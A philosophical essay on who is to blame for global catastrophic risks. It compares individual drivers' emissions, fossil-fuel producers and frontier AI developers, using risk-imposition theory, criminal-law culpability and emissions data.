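# Diffuse and concentrated responsibility for global catastrophic risk: emissions, nuclear weapons and frontier AI

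## What it means to be responsible for a risk

Global catastrophic risks are dangers that could kill or ruin people in every part of the world. Climate change, nuclear war and disasters involving advanced AI result from human actions, unlike an asteroid strike, so it makes sense to ask who is responsible for them. The number of people involved varies enormously. Someone who drives to work adds a few kilograms of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, as do billions of others. The president of the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. The head of a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, can decide with a few colleagues to release a model that might endanger everyone.

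FJehn (2026) draws much the same contrast in *Who shapes global risk?*: one person's lifestyle cannot meaningfully change atmospheric carbon dioxide levels, very few companies build powerful new models, and the president's four key advisers cannot block a launch. An obvious inference is that the executive deserves more blame than the driver. Before testing it, we need to know what it means to blame someone for a risk, since much of the harm has not happened and may never happen.

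### Wronging people without hurting them

Imposing a risk on people means exposing them to a chance of harm they did not choose, whether or not the harm occurs. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) starts with the example of a man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeper. He loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeper's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and the sleeper never finds out. The man still seems to have violated the sleeper's rights. No amount of pleasure could justify what he did, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop him, and the state could fairly punish him afterwards.

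Criminal law can work this way too. The Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person* makes it a misdemeanor to recklessly do something that may put someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt.

The alternative is to judge risky acts by how they turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of a bridge that must carry one very heavy transport and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the bridge holds. If an act is right whenever it turns out well, the decision not to reinforce the bridge was right, which is hard to believe. Judging by outcomes is also impractical for global catastrophes, because the judgment would come too late to be of any use.

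Philosophers agree less about why risk needs a justification at all. Oberdiek raised the question in *The Moral Significance of Risking* (2012), pointing out that the idea of negligence presupposes an answer. Some philosophers hold that a risk is itself a harm, because it frustrates people's interests or diminishes their autonomy. Others think it harms people only through effects such as distress, so they have to explain the sleeper's case some other way.

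Whatever the explanation, it cannot forbid all risk. Making toast carries some chance, perhaps one in billions, of a fire that kills a neighbour, but neighbours have no right that we not make it. Smith gives two cases against the natural solution, which is to set a threshold, say one in 500,000, below which a risk wrongs no one. In the first, the roulette player picks at random from 100,000 revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. The probability of death is below the threshold, but the act is still outrageous. In the second, someone can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, which gives one neighbour a one-in-a-thousand chance of poisoning, or in a river, which gives a million people a one-in-a-million chance each. The threshold rule favours the river, although the probability that at least one person is poisoned there (if the chances are independent) is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about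 63%.

Every global risk threatens many people, but global risks differ in how many people contribute to them. A driver is one of a very large number of people whose emissions add to climate risk, while a president who can order a nuclear strike is one of the few people who contribute to the risk of nuclear war in that way.

Smith's own solution is that probability captures only one kind of risk. Another kind depends on whether the harm, if it happened, would need a special explanation. Explaining a death by toaster would take extra factors such as faulty wiring, a gas leak and a sleeping householder. These are outside the toast-maker's awareness and control, so they reduce the toast-maker's responsibility. A roulette death needs no special explanation, because the bullet had to be somewhere, and the player would be fully responsible however many revolvers there were. If Smith is right, a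 low probability is not in itself an excuse.

Driving needs a different defence, since its dangers are neither negligible nor rare. The Stanford entry suggests reciprocity, in which motorists endanger one another and all gain from the arrangement. This defence works tolerably for crashes but badly for emissions, because people born in 2090 cannot expose today's drivers to any risk. It is also unclear what risks eight billion people may impose on an AI company in exchange for the ones it imposes on them.

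### Four parts of authorship

Nearly everyone imposes some risk, so the bare concept cannot rank a driver against a president. A ranking needs an account of how far each is the author of the risk, and authorship has four parts:

- Causal share is the fraction of the cause that the agent supplies, such as tonnes emitted out of all tonnes.
- Difference made is how much worse the outcome, or its probability, is than if the agent had not acted.
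- Control is the power to decide whether the risk arises, how large it gets and whether it stops.
- Foresight is what the agent knew, or should have known, about the danger at the time.

A causal share in a harm, control over it and foresight of it can belong to different people. Suppose a balcony would collapse under ten or more people, and twelve party guests of equal weight walked out onto it. Each guest supplied a twelfth of the load, but none made a difference to whether it collapsed, because the other eleven would have brought it down anyway (philosophers call this overdetermination). The host was in the kitchen and added nothing to the load, but had the only key to the balcony door and could have locked it. A neighbour had read the surveyor's letter about the rusted supports, but was on a plane and could do nothing. If two guests had gone home early, each of the remaining ten would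 have made the difference between a safe balcony and a collapse, with no more control or foresight than before.

It seems odd that the twelve guests should score nothing for difference made while the ten score everything. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a measure that softens the jump. An agent's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, N is zero and each of the six winners has degree 1. On the balcony two other guests would have to leave, which gives each of the twelve 1/3. These degrees add up to four rather than one, so they are not slices of a fixed whole. (Whether blame comes in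 slices at all is a separate dispute.)

Chockler and Halpern treat foresight separately, as part of blame, which they define as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what the agent knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle holds live bullets and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has blame 1/10. A person can even cause harm that they could not reasonably have foreseen. In *Brute Luck and Responsibility*, Vallentyne mentions someone who sets off an explosion by flicking a light switch that another person has secretly wired to a bomb.

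None of these numbers measures culpability, the degree to which an agent deserves blame given what the agent controlled, knew and could have done instead. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions don't measure it, because they leave out intentions and alternatives. They note that nobody could judge Truman's decision to drop the atomic bombs without considering what else he might have done.

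### Recklessness and negligence

Criminal law has precise terms for what an agent knew. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, distinguishes four kinds of culpability. People act purposely when a result is their aim, and knowingly when they are practically certain of it. A president who orders a nuclear strike on a city causes the resulting deaths purposely or knowingly. Drivers and AI developers do not aim at a catastrophe and are not practically certain that a particular trip or model will cause one, so the other two kinds, recklessness and negligence, matter more for them.

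A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of the harm, while a negligent person "should be aware" of such a risk but is not. Ignoring the risk is reckless only if it departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation, and missing it is negligent only if it departs grossly from the care a reasonable person would take. A host who read the surveyor's letter and still waved the guests outside was reckless. A host who never opened the letter was at most negligent. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* calls negligence the least condemnable of the four states of mind because it is inadvertent. A "person" under the Code can be a corporation, so an oil producer or an AI company may itself be reckless, as may its chief executive.

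Knowingly taking a large risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable. The Hawaii commentary quotes the reporter who drafted the Code on a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient, reasonably believing that the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon knows the risk is large but is not reckless. Judges of fact must weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the person knew about. The reporter admitted that any statement of the final standard begs the question. An AI developer who argues that a less careful rival would otherwise build the same system is using the surgeon's defence, and the developer's awareness of the danger does not refute it.

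### Many hands

When many officials contribute in many ways to a government's decisions, it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called this the problem of many hands. He argued for holding officials personally responsible, using a causal test (did this official contribute?) and a volitional one (did the official act freely and with knowledge?). He rejected the two standard alternatives, which assign responsibility to whoever is at the top or to the group as a whole. He also examined when officials' excuses under each test succeed.

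Decades later, Thompson returned to the subject in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014). He observes that investigators of a huge oil spill may find no individual who caused the environmental damage, but they can find people who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it looks, because competent managers should expect common kinds of failure even when they cannot predict which subordinate will fail. But even after everyone has received the blame they deserve, the harm can exceed the sum of what the individuals did.

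Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that claims of shortfalls in individual responsibility are made too quickly, and blame the method behind them. It helps to distinguish cases where no individual is responsible for an outcome from cases where several people are each responsible for a different feature of it, and the only problem is that no one is responsible for the whole.

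Thompson was writing about organisations, where people hold offices, report to superiors and keep minutes of meetings. That describes an AI company but not motorists, so a company decision that looks concentrated from outside may involve many people. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) goes further and argues that responsibility for what a model does must extend to everyone whose judgment the model reflects.

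Simply counting the hands can mislead, because contributors are seldom equal. If three companies emit 80%, 10% and 10% of a pollutant, "three contributors" overstates how widely the emissions are spread. The effective number of contributors corrects for this:

N_eff = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the contributors' shares, which add up to 1. For the three companies, the squared shares add up to 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66, so N_eff is about 1.5. If each emitted a third, N_eff would be exactly 3. If we pick a unit of the pollutant at random and look up the share of the company that emitted it, a company with share s is picked with probability s, so the average share we find is the sum of the squares. N_eff is one divided by that average, which is the number of equal companies that would give the same average.

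The formula measures shares, not control. If one of the companies with a 10% share owned the pipeline that all three depend on, and could close it tomorrow, N_eff would still be 1.5. In the balcony example, N_eff is 12, and the sum leaves out the host, even though the host has the key.

### The argument

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compared a taxi driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then about to release the model GPT-5. The taxi driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström argued that Altman owed the world even more restraint. Far more was at stake, no one had reliable probabilities, and the taxi driver had at least asked the passengers. But both of these men hold the danger in their own hands. The comparison with climate change changes that feature,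 and the argument from it goes like this:

1. Other things being equal, an agent's culpability for imposing a risk rises with the agent's causal share, difference made, control and foresight.
2. The developers of frontier AI score higher on these four than the people and companies whose emissions change the climate.
3. So the developers' risk imposition is more clearly culpable than the emitters'.

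Each premise has a weakness. In the first, "other things being equal" has to cover the size of the risk and the purpose behind it, as the surgeon example shows. The second depends on whether developers are compared with, say, a commuter or an oil company. It also assumes that developers rank above emitters on all four parts. If developers have more control but make less difference, perhaps because a competitor would have built the same model, the conclusion depends on how much each part counts.

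The argument also has a logical gap, because its premises support "more culpable" while its conclusion is "more clearly culpable". Someone who poisons a stranger and leaves no trace is more culpable than a shopkeeper caught on camera carelessly mislabelling nuts, but the shopkeeper is more clearly culpable. Clarity depends on the evidence and on who is willing to look for it. The US commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 chose not to assign individual blame, and Thompson reports one co-chair's explanation that a list of bad actors would have blown the commission apart. That decision did not change how much blame any official deserved. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs the further premise that concentrated authorship makes an agent's share, control and knowledge easier to establish.

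One group can also deserve more blame in total than another even though each of its members deserves less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of a billion drivers deserves one unit of blame and each of a hundred AI executives deserves a million. Each executive then deserves a million times as much blame as each driver, but the drivers together deserve a billion units and the executives a hundred million. The argument compares individual agents, whether people or companies, so the claim that humanity's emissions are the greater wrong overall may be true but doesn't contradict it.

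## One person's emissions

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) asks whether it is wrong to drive a gas-guzzling SUV purely for fun. He goes through the moral principles that might forbid it and finds no defensible one that does. Philosophers have argued about the example ever since, because the driver has none of the usual excuses, such as commuting or fetching medicine, and could have gone for a walk instead. If even this driver does nothing wrong, hardly anyone's everyday emissions are blameworthy.

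### The case for the driver

The obvious reason not to take the drive is that we shouldn't harm other people. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for global warming, which will continue if the driver stays at home and wouldn't happen if nobody else emitted anything. He admits that an act can cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car with a passenger inside off a cliff, three would be enough, and you join in. You help to cause the death, but in his view only because you intend it and are doing something unusual. Sunday drivers don't intend to warm the planet, and plenty of people drive for fun. He compares the driver to someone who pours a quart of water into a river that is already in flood.

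He rejects three other principles by counterexample. The first is that the drive is wrong because it ought to be illegal, but someone who thinks gas taxes should be higher has no duty to mail the government the difference. The second is that we shouldn't join groups whose actions together cause harm. He replies that if everyone at an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers miss their flights, one more person may as well talk too. The third is that we shouldn't do what would be disastrous if everyone did it, which would mean that nobody could choose to remain childless.

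Sinnott-Armstrong does think that governments must act on climate change and individuals must push them to do so. He would rather people campaign to outlaw Sunday drives while still enjoying them than give them up and feel virtuous for doing so.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018), in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, defended a slightly more careful thesis, that nobody is morally required to refrain from emitting reasonable amounts of greenhouse gases just for enjoyment. They hold that an act should be judged by the difference it makes, which can't be found by dividing a group's effects by the number of acts. They also suggest that climate harm is emergent, a property of the whole that its parts lack. They add that if any harm above zero were enough to forbid an act, we would have to give up cooked food and warm water. Improbable Research's notice of the paper, *'JoyGuzzling'* (2018),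 quotes their concession that refraining may still be "optimal or virtuous" and their claim that the causal pathways from emissions to extreme weather are fiendishly complex.

Skjerve and Lavik (2019), in *Don't Join the Joyride*, attack several of these steps. Their character Arthur hates humanity and wants to damage the environment, so every Sunday he spends an hour burning petrol in a big engine behind his house. Arthur's behaviour is intentional and unusual, but it would be absurd to say that he causes climate change and that a driver with the same emissions doesn't. The airport example also depends on little being at stake. If paramedics were trying to save people after a crash in the terminal and couldn't hear one another, "everyone else is shouting" would be a terrible excuse. The arguments for the driver also work equally well for someone who can't be bothered to vote, which is a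 problem for the view that people should act politically instead.

Their reply about cooked food is convincing. A small harm is a reason against an act, and we weigh it against the act's benefits. Pinching a stranger's finger for no reason is wrong even if it hurts for only a second, while cooking dinner can be worth a small harm to others. A joyride has little benefit to weigh against its harm, so the dispute is about whether the harm from one drive is zero or only small.

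### What a drive costs

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The philosopher John Nolt estimated that an average American's lifetime emissions cause the serious suffering or death of one or two people. In *A "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" for Climate Change?*, Avram Hiller uses this estimate to calculate the expected harm of a single outing. Hiller puts the serious expected harm at 0.43 person-hours per kilogram of CO2-equivalent (greenhouse gases converted to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect). A 25-mile drive emits 14.1 kg, so it causes about six person-hours of expected harm. Hiller calls this ruining someone's afternoon, and compares it to inviting a friend out for the day and leaving her stranded until evening.

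He also expresses the harm as a risk. If an afternoon is a quarter of a day, a life of about 25,000 days contains 100,000 afternoons, so the drive has the same expected harm as a 1 in 100,000 chance of ruining somebody's life. On these figures, about 1,400 tonnes of emissions would ruin one life.

Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, objects that Nolt gives no argument for his starting assumption that the emissions of people now living will kill or seriously harm 4% of the world's population. Cullity instead starts from an estimate that climate change killed 300,000 people in 2010 and seriously affected 325 million. He assumes that carbon dioxide levels off at 470 parts per million, that temperatures settle at 1.8 degrees above pre-industrial levels, and that harm rises in proportion to warming. This gives 540,000 deaths a year and, over a thousand years, 540 million deaths and 585 billion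 serious effects, such as losing a livelihood. Someone in a high-emitting country contributes about one two-billionth of total emissions over a lifetime, so their share is roughly a quarter of a death and 290 serious effects.

Cullity regards this as a lower bound, because the underlying figures omit many kinds of harm and the second degree of warming will probably do more damage than the first. But his method inflates the estimate in one respect, because it attributes all 1.8 degrees of warming to emissions during his lifetime, although people who died before he was born caused some of it.

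Cullity's estimate comes to about one death per 4,300 tonnes, assuming a person emits 16.5 tonnes a year for seventy years. Daniel Bressler's 2021 paper on the mortality cost of carbon, meaning the number of extra deaths from each additional tonne, gives a similar figure of one expected death by 2100 for every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020. The match is partly luck, since Bressler counts only deaths from temperature changes up to 2100, while Cullity includes disease and malnutrition and covers a millennium. On either figure, the Sunday drive has roughly a 1 in 300,000 chance of killing someone.

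No particular person faces that chance. If everyone now alive shared it equally, each person's risk would be about one in 2.4 quadrillion. The driver is like the person who dumps a chemical in a river used by a million people, except that the driver's emissions spread the risk across the whole world.

The six hours of harm might come as one large harm that probably won't happen, or as billions of tiny harms that certainly will. Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) discusses the philosopher Julia Nefsky's distinction between a very small chance of making a difference and a chance of making only a very small difference. In *Collective Action, Climate Change, and the Ethical Significance of Futility*, Budolfson argues that this distinction matters a great deal. He imagines 10,000 men who are about to suffer an hour of torture, each from a machine with its dial at 9,999.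 You must either turn every dial up by one imperceptible notch or subject another man to the full 9,999. Turning up the dials adds more units of pain in total but is clearly the better choice, so he concludes that tiny harms don't simply add up.

This is a good objection to the claim that a drive ruins someone's afternoon, if no one actually loses an afternoon. It is much weaker against the claim that a drive has a small chance of causing a death. Cullity points out that deaths are discrete, so a drive can't kill three-millionths of a person, and that a warmer world has extra storms and epidemics as well as slightly worse versions of those that would have happened anyway.

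### Broome's two routes to harm

In *Against Denialism*, Broome (2019) calls philosophers "individual denialists" if they say that one person's emissions do no harm. He argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do expected harm. Two facts about the climate support his view.

Weather is chaotic, so a tiny disturbance now can produce entirely different weather later. Broome, quoted in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"* (Bakshi 2023), says that after a few decades a Sunday drive will have moved typhoons to different times and places, and caused "a completely different group of people to be exposed to cholera". The drive is therefore very likely to harm some people and save others. But Broome thinks good and bad effects are about equally likely, so chaos alone gives the driver no reason to stay at home.

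More carbon dioxide also means more damage on average. Cullity cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, as finding that long-term warming is roughly proportional to total emissions (the link between warming and harm is less regular). Some of the damage is fairly gradual, as when drinking water runs low and people have to work harder to fetch it. Broome measures the expected harm of an emission by the social cost of carbon, an economic estimate of the damage from one extra tonne. He argues that if every emission did exactly zero harm, all of them together would do zero harm too.

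The drive is like loading a die very slightly and rolling it again. The new roll may be better or worse than the old one, and nobody will ever know which, but a bad result is now slightly more likely.

Scientists may yet find that most small disturbances die out before they can move a storm. Cullity reports expert opinion that this normally happens, with exceptions. Most drives would then cause no harm, and a few would trigger an extra disaster. He thinks the moral question would be the same, since drivers can't tell which kind of drive they are making.

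### Thresholds

The staircase has a simple mathematical model. Suppose that every N units of emissions trigger N units of harm all at once, and that nothing happens in between. If you have no idea how close the total is to the next step, your unit has a 1 in N chance of triggering it, so its expected harm is

(1/N) × N = 1.

N cancels out. Alastair Norcross applied this reasoning to factory farming. If the chicken industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a difference, but that difference would be a quarter of a million birds a year.

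The steps don't even have to be equal. Let H(k) be the total harm after k units of emissions. The extra harm from unit k is H(k) − H(k − 1), and when we add up these differences for units 1 to n, everything cancels except H(n) − H(0). So the average extra harm per unit is

[H(n) − H(0)] / n,

whatever shape the staircase has. Someone whose unit is equally likely to be any of the n should expect to do this average amount of harm.

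Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, objects to the words "equally likely". In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. A neighbour burns the leftovers in a stove. If sales ever exceeded 18,000, Richard would print 25,000 the next month, so the 18,001st sale would lead to 5,000 more shirts. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, its chance of being that sale would have to be 1 in 5,000. But anyone who knows Richard's sales figures knows that the chance is far smaller, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

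Budolfson thinks real supply chains work like this. Supermarkets throw out some meat every week, and one customer's decision is absorbed by this waste before it reaches a farmer. These buffers can be small as long as they are reliable. If they cut the probability from 1/N to 1/(1,000N), expected harm falls from one unit to a thousandth of a unit.

The climate differs from Richard's basement in two ways. First, his customers know where the threshold is and that sales are nowhere near it, whereas the climate has many thresholds and nobody knows where they are. As Skjerve and Lavik point out, one rise in sea level makes some Pacific islands uninhabitable and another floods Miami. Hiller argues that when we don't know where the thresholds are, expected harm rises almost in a straight line with emissions. Second, Richard's count goes back to zero every month, whereas carbon dioxide accumulates,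 so a kilogram that triggers no harm this year can still help to trigger some in 2070. Budolfson himself quotes an estimate that about a fifth of carbon dioxide emissions stay in the atmosphere for many millennia.

Buffers may matter more when people buy gasoline. Burning a gallon puts carbon dioxide in the air, but declining to buy it may not leave a gallon's worth of oil in the ground, because the price might fall very slightly and someone else might burn it. Hiller accepts that the consequentialist case against driving would fail if abstaining made no difference to total emissions. He doesn't think we can be sure that it makes none, and partial replacement would only reduce his six-hour figure.

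In his unpublished paper on futility, Budolfson makes a different argument about the climate. If your drive pushed the world over a tipping point, someone else's emissions would have done so at essentially the same moment, because billions of people are emitting all the time. Skipping the drive wouldn't noticeably delay the disaster.

This argument is persuasive for thresholds that the world will cross anyway. But emissions will stop one day, if only because fuel runs out, and by then the world will have crossed some thresholds and not others. Leaving replacement aside, your 14.1 kg makes the final total 14.1 kg higher, and if a threshold lies in that gap, no later emissions would have crossed it without yours. Budolfson allows that deep cuts are possible, but he compares planning for them to voting after the polls have closed, on the off chance that officials will count your ballot. The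 comparison fails because everything emitted before emissions end adds to the final total.

He adds that if emissions were wrong because of their risk, it would also be wrong to put a boat in the ocean, which raises the sea level, or to boil water for tea every day. But a boat raises the sea level only while it is afloat, whereas carbon dioxide traps heat for centuries. And if boiling the water does carry a small expected harm, the sensible conclusion is that the tea is worth that harm.

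In *When is inefficacy objectionable*, Chappell (2020) identifies a problem with relying on buffers. He thinks the strongest arguments against one person bothering to change are equally good arguments against a whole group of like-minded people doing so. Someone who uses them to defend the Sunday drive can't easily also say that we should all cut back together.

### Breathing, offsets and averages

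Bakshi raises several objections to Broome, some stronger than others. One is that the argument would forbid breathing. People exhale about a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, so a Sunday drive emits as much as two weeks of breathing, and anyone who could comfortably skip one breath every two days would be obliged to do so. The natural answer is that breathing adds almost no carbon dioxide overall, because the carbon in our breath came from food and plants had recently taken it out of the air. Bakshi says that Broome can't give this answer because he cares only about expected harm. But on the second of Broome's routes, through the average damage from more emissions, an act's expected harm depends on whether it adds carbon dioxide overall.

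Another objection is that staying at home also disturbs the atmosphere, so by Broome's reasoning it also does expected harm and the driver acts wrongly either way. This would be serious if Broome relied on chaos alone. Either choice will change when and where typhoons form, but only the drive adds 14.1 kg of carbon dioxide from fossil fuel.

The objection about offsets is harder to answer. Broome recommends offsetting emissions by paying to remove an equal amount of carbon dioxide from the air, and says that people who do this successfully do no harm by emitting. Bakshi replies that removing different molecules at a different time won't restore the original weather, so there will still be victims who would otherwise have been safe. Budolfson makes a similar objection with an example in which Ben has always wanted to throw darts into Joe's body. Several other people are about to do so, and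 Ben pays one of them to stop, then throws that person's darts himself. Joe is hit by no more darts than he would have been otherwise, but Ben has plainly harmed him. Unlike Ben, the driver isn't aiming at anyone, and a genuine offset returns the expected number of victims to what it was. That is a good reason to buy offsets, but it doesn't justify the driver in claiming to have harmed no one.

Bakshi's most interesting objection is that Broome begs the question. Economists calculate the social cost of carbon from large differences in emissions, not from single Sunday drives. One model compares two futures that differ by a billion tonnes of carbon and divides the difference in damage by a billion. A denialist can accept that a billion tonnes does enormous damage and still deny that a kilogram does any. The arithmetic in the threshold model partly answers this objection. The total harm from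 a billion tonnes is the sum of what each successive kilogram adds, so if the total is large, the kilograms can't all be harmless. It doesn't follow that a particular kilogram does the average amount of harm. That conclusion also requires that the driver have no evidence that the kilogram is unusual, and Sunday drivers don't seem to have such evidence.

Bakshi also accuses Broome of treating responsibility as a fixed total that we can divide among emitters. But an estimate of expected harm measures only how much more harm to expect if someone drives, not how much blame the driver deserves.

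### Necessities, luxuries and excuses

A family burning fuel to cook its only meal may emit as much as someone out for a Sunday drive. The philosopher Henry Shue distinguished subsistence emissions, which people need to survive, from luxury emissions. Budolfson agrees that subsistence emissions are permissible and that any fair international scheme would have to guarantee them to everyone. But he notes that most of what people in rich countries emit falls between cooking to stay alive and driving for fun, and a right to survive doesn't determine which of those emissions are acceptable.

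*Against Sinnott-Armstrong* (Vance 2025) includes an attempt to justify subsistence emissions by causal impotence, the idea that one person's emissions are too small to do harm. On its own, this argument would equally excuse the Sunday drive, since a kilogram of emissions has the same effect on the atmosphere whatever its purpose. Necessity is a better reason for treating the two differently. The family has no acceptable alternative, much like a surgeon whose patient has no safer chance, whereas the Sunday driver could read a book instead.

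A commuter with no bus service is closer to the family. Such people choose their trips, but not where the roads went or how their city generates electricity. Budolfson's argument from futility is meant for them. He holds that people needn't make significant sacrifices when almost everyone else is refusing to cooperate and the sacrifice would achieve next to nothing. Refusing such a sacrifice is different from free-riding on other people's efforts. He explicitly excludes wasteful emissions, which people could avoid without giving up anything important, so his argument doesn't cover the joyride.

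Cullity asks how much responsibility an emitter would bear if harm did result. His comparison is with someone whose noise adds to the stress of a neighbourhood and helps to provoke a violent man into an assault. The noise-maker may have made a difference, but most of the responsibility belongs to the attacker. Cullity finds four reasons to reduce an emitter's responsibility in a similar way:

- The emitter slightly enlarges an existing threat and doesn't create a new one.
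- People know about the threat and can take steps to protect themselves.
- Governments could remove it, and would have to go on failing for a thousand years before the harm reached his estimate.
- Poverty and injustice largely determine who suffers.

The second reason is weak when applied to the people most at risk, who are often too poor to protect themselves. The third is stronger, because other people's later decisions come between the drive and much of the harm. These points don't eliminate the individual emitter's responsibility, but Cullity concludes that they leave the case against the emitter uncertain, at least on his low estimate of the harm.

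He also considers the Londoners who heated their homes with coal before the Clean Air Act of 1956. The Great Smog of 1952 killed an estimated 12,000 people. One might say that the householders had a duty to support a change in the law, but could keep burning coal until it came. Cullity doesn't think this excuses doing nothing about one's own emissions. He thinks we have reason to join a worthwhile collective effort even when our own part makes no difference, just as we should pay our bus fare even though the bus would run without it.

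Cost is a poor excuse for the Sunday driver. At the $10 to $15 a tonne that Cullity gives for offsets, cancelling out 14.1 kg would cost about twenty cents, assuming the offset works. Offsetting a lifetime of emissions, including those already in the air, would cost about $500 a year. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for anyone who has followed the news in recent decades. But the driver probably isn't reckless in the sense of the Model Penal Code, which requires a gross departure from how law-abiding people behave, because law-abiding people go for drives too. Sinnott-Armstrong's point about unusual acts works better as an account of blame than as a theory of causation, because doing what everyone does can make a person less blameworthy without making the act harmless.

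The driver's causal share is minute, since 14.1 kg is about four parts in ten trillion of the 36 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that people emit each year. The trip probably does make a small difference, around six hours of serious harm or a 1 in 300,000 chance of a death. The driver has adequate foresight, knowing roughly what emissions do but not whom they will harm. The driver has complete control over the trip but almost none over the warming. If someone who emits 16.5 tonnes a year for seventy years could undo all of those emissions, that would cancel about one second of the world's emissions.

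## The companies that produce fossil fuels

Climate change has far fewer contributors if we count the companies that extract fossil fuels rather than the billions of people who burn them. In 2024, oil and gas from Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, put about 1,650 million tonnes of carbon dioxide into the air, as much as 117 billion Sunday drives. That equals more than two weeks of the world's emissions, while one driver's lifetime emissions equal a second.

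### Counting by producer

The think tank InfluenceMap hosts the Carbon Majors database, which covers 178 of the largest producers of oil, gas, coal and cement, with data going back to 1854. For each fuel, researchers multiply a company's production figures, which are mostly self-reported, by the carbon that each unit of the fuel releases when burned. They add emissions from the company's own operations, such as flaring and methane leaks.

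The 166 producers that still exist account for 80% of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and cement released in 2024. Thirty-two companies account for over half, down from 38 five years earlier, and the top 20 account for 41.8%. Aramco is the largest, with 4.3%, followed by Coal India and the Chinese coal company CHN Energy with 3.9% each. State-owned companies account for more than 53% of the world total and investor-owned companies for about 24%.

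The effective number of contributors is one divided by the sum of the squares of these shares. For the top 20, the squares add up to about 0.0107. How much the other 58.2% of emissions adds depends on how many producers it comes from. If it came from a vast number of tiny producers, it would add almost nothing, and the effective number would be 1/0.0107, or about 93. If it came from 58 companies with about 1% each, the largest share of any company outside the top 20, it would add about 0.0059, and the effective number would be about 60. Using the shares of all 166 producers gives an effective number of about 80.

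The effective number of contributors depends on what we count as one contributor. The database lists 31 Chinese companies, which together account for 22.8% of global emissions. The Chinese state owns most of them, and counting all 31 as one contributor would lower the effective number from about 80 to about 16.

Mergers raise a similar problem, because the database assigns everything a company ever produced to whoever buys it. ExxonMobil's historical total includes oil that Mobil sold long before the two companies merged in 1999. The database attributes the largest share of all historical emissions, 6.5%, to the Soviet Union, which no longer exists, so a causal share can remain on record even after everyone who might deserve blame for it has died.

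### Removing one company's emissions

A company's share of emissions doesn't tell us how much harm the emissions did. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, estimated the harm by comparing the actual world with one in which a single company's emissions never reached the atmosphere. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run a simple climate model with all historical emissions, then run it again after subtracting one company's carbon dioxide and methane. The difference is the warming that the company's emissions caused. For Chevron it is about 0.025 °C in 2020, out of a little over 1 °C.
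2. Convert this global warming into local extreme heat, measured by the temperature of the five hottest days of the year in each state or province. Eighty runs of more detailed climate models supply the conversion rates.
3. Apply a damage function, which is a statistical estimate of how extreme heat affects economic growth. In the tropics, an extra degree on the five hottest days costs more than one percentage point of growth, while temperate regions lose little. The economy recovers within two or three years, and the calculation allows for this.
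4. Add up the losses in both versions of history and take the difference.

Callahan and Mankin repeat the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain quantities. They find that extreme heat from the emissions of 111 companies cost the world $28 trillion between 1991 and 2020, with a 90% range of $12 trillion to $49 trillion. Chevron's share is $1.98 trillion, almost as much as Aramco's $2.05 trillion. Chevron's current emissions are less than a third of Aramco's, but it has been emitting on a large scale for longer.

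Estimates for single events are less certain. Chevron's emissions added about $29 billion to the cost of the 2012 heatwave in the United States. For the 2010 Russian heatwave, the central estimate is a loss of $2.8 billion, but estimates range from a gain of $1 billion to a loss of nearly $8 billion.

Most of the doubts about whether a single drive does any harm do not apply to emissions as large as Aramco's. A buffer in the climate could not plausibly have absorbed the company's 1,650 million tonnes of carbon dioxide for 2024. Bressler's estimate of deaths per tonne would imply that those emissions alone will kill about 370,000 people by 2100.

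Callahan and Mankin also find that losses rise almost linearly with emissions, by about $834 billion for each percentage point of total historical emissions. This is good evidence that small contributions do roughly proportional harm. It also slightly weakens the case for blaming only the companies, since we could run the same calculation for one person and get a much smaller loss.

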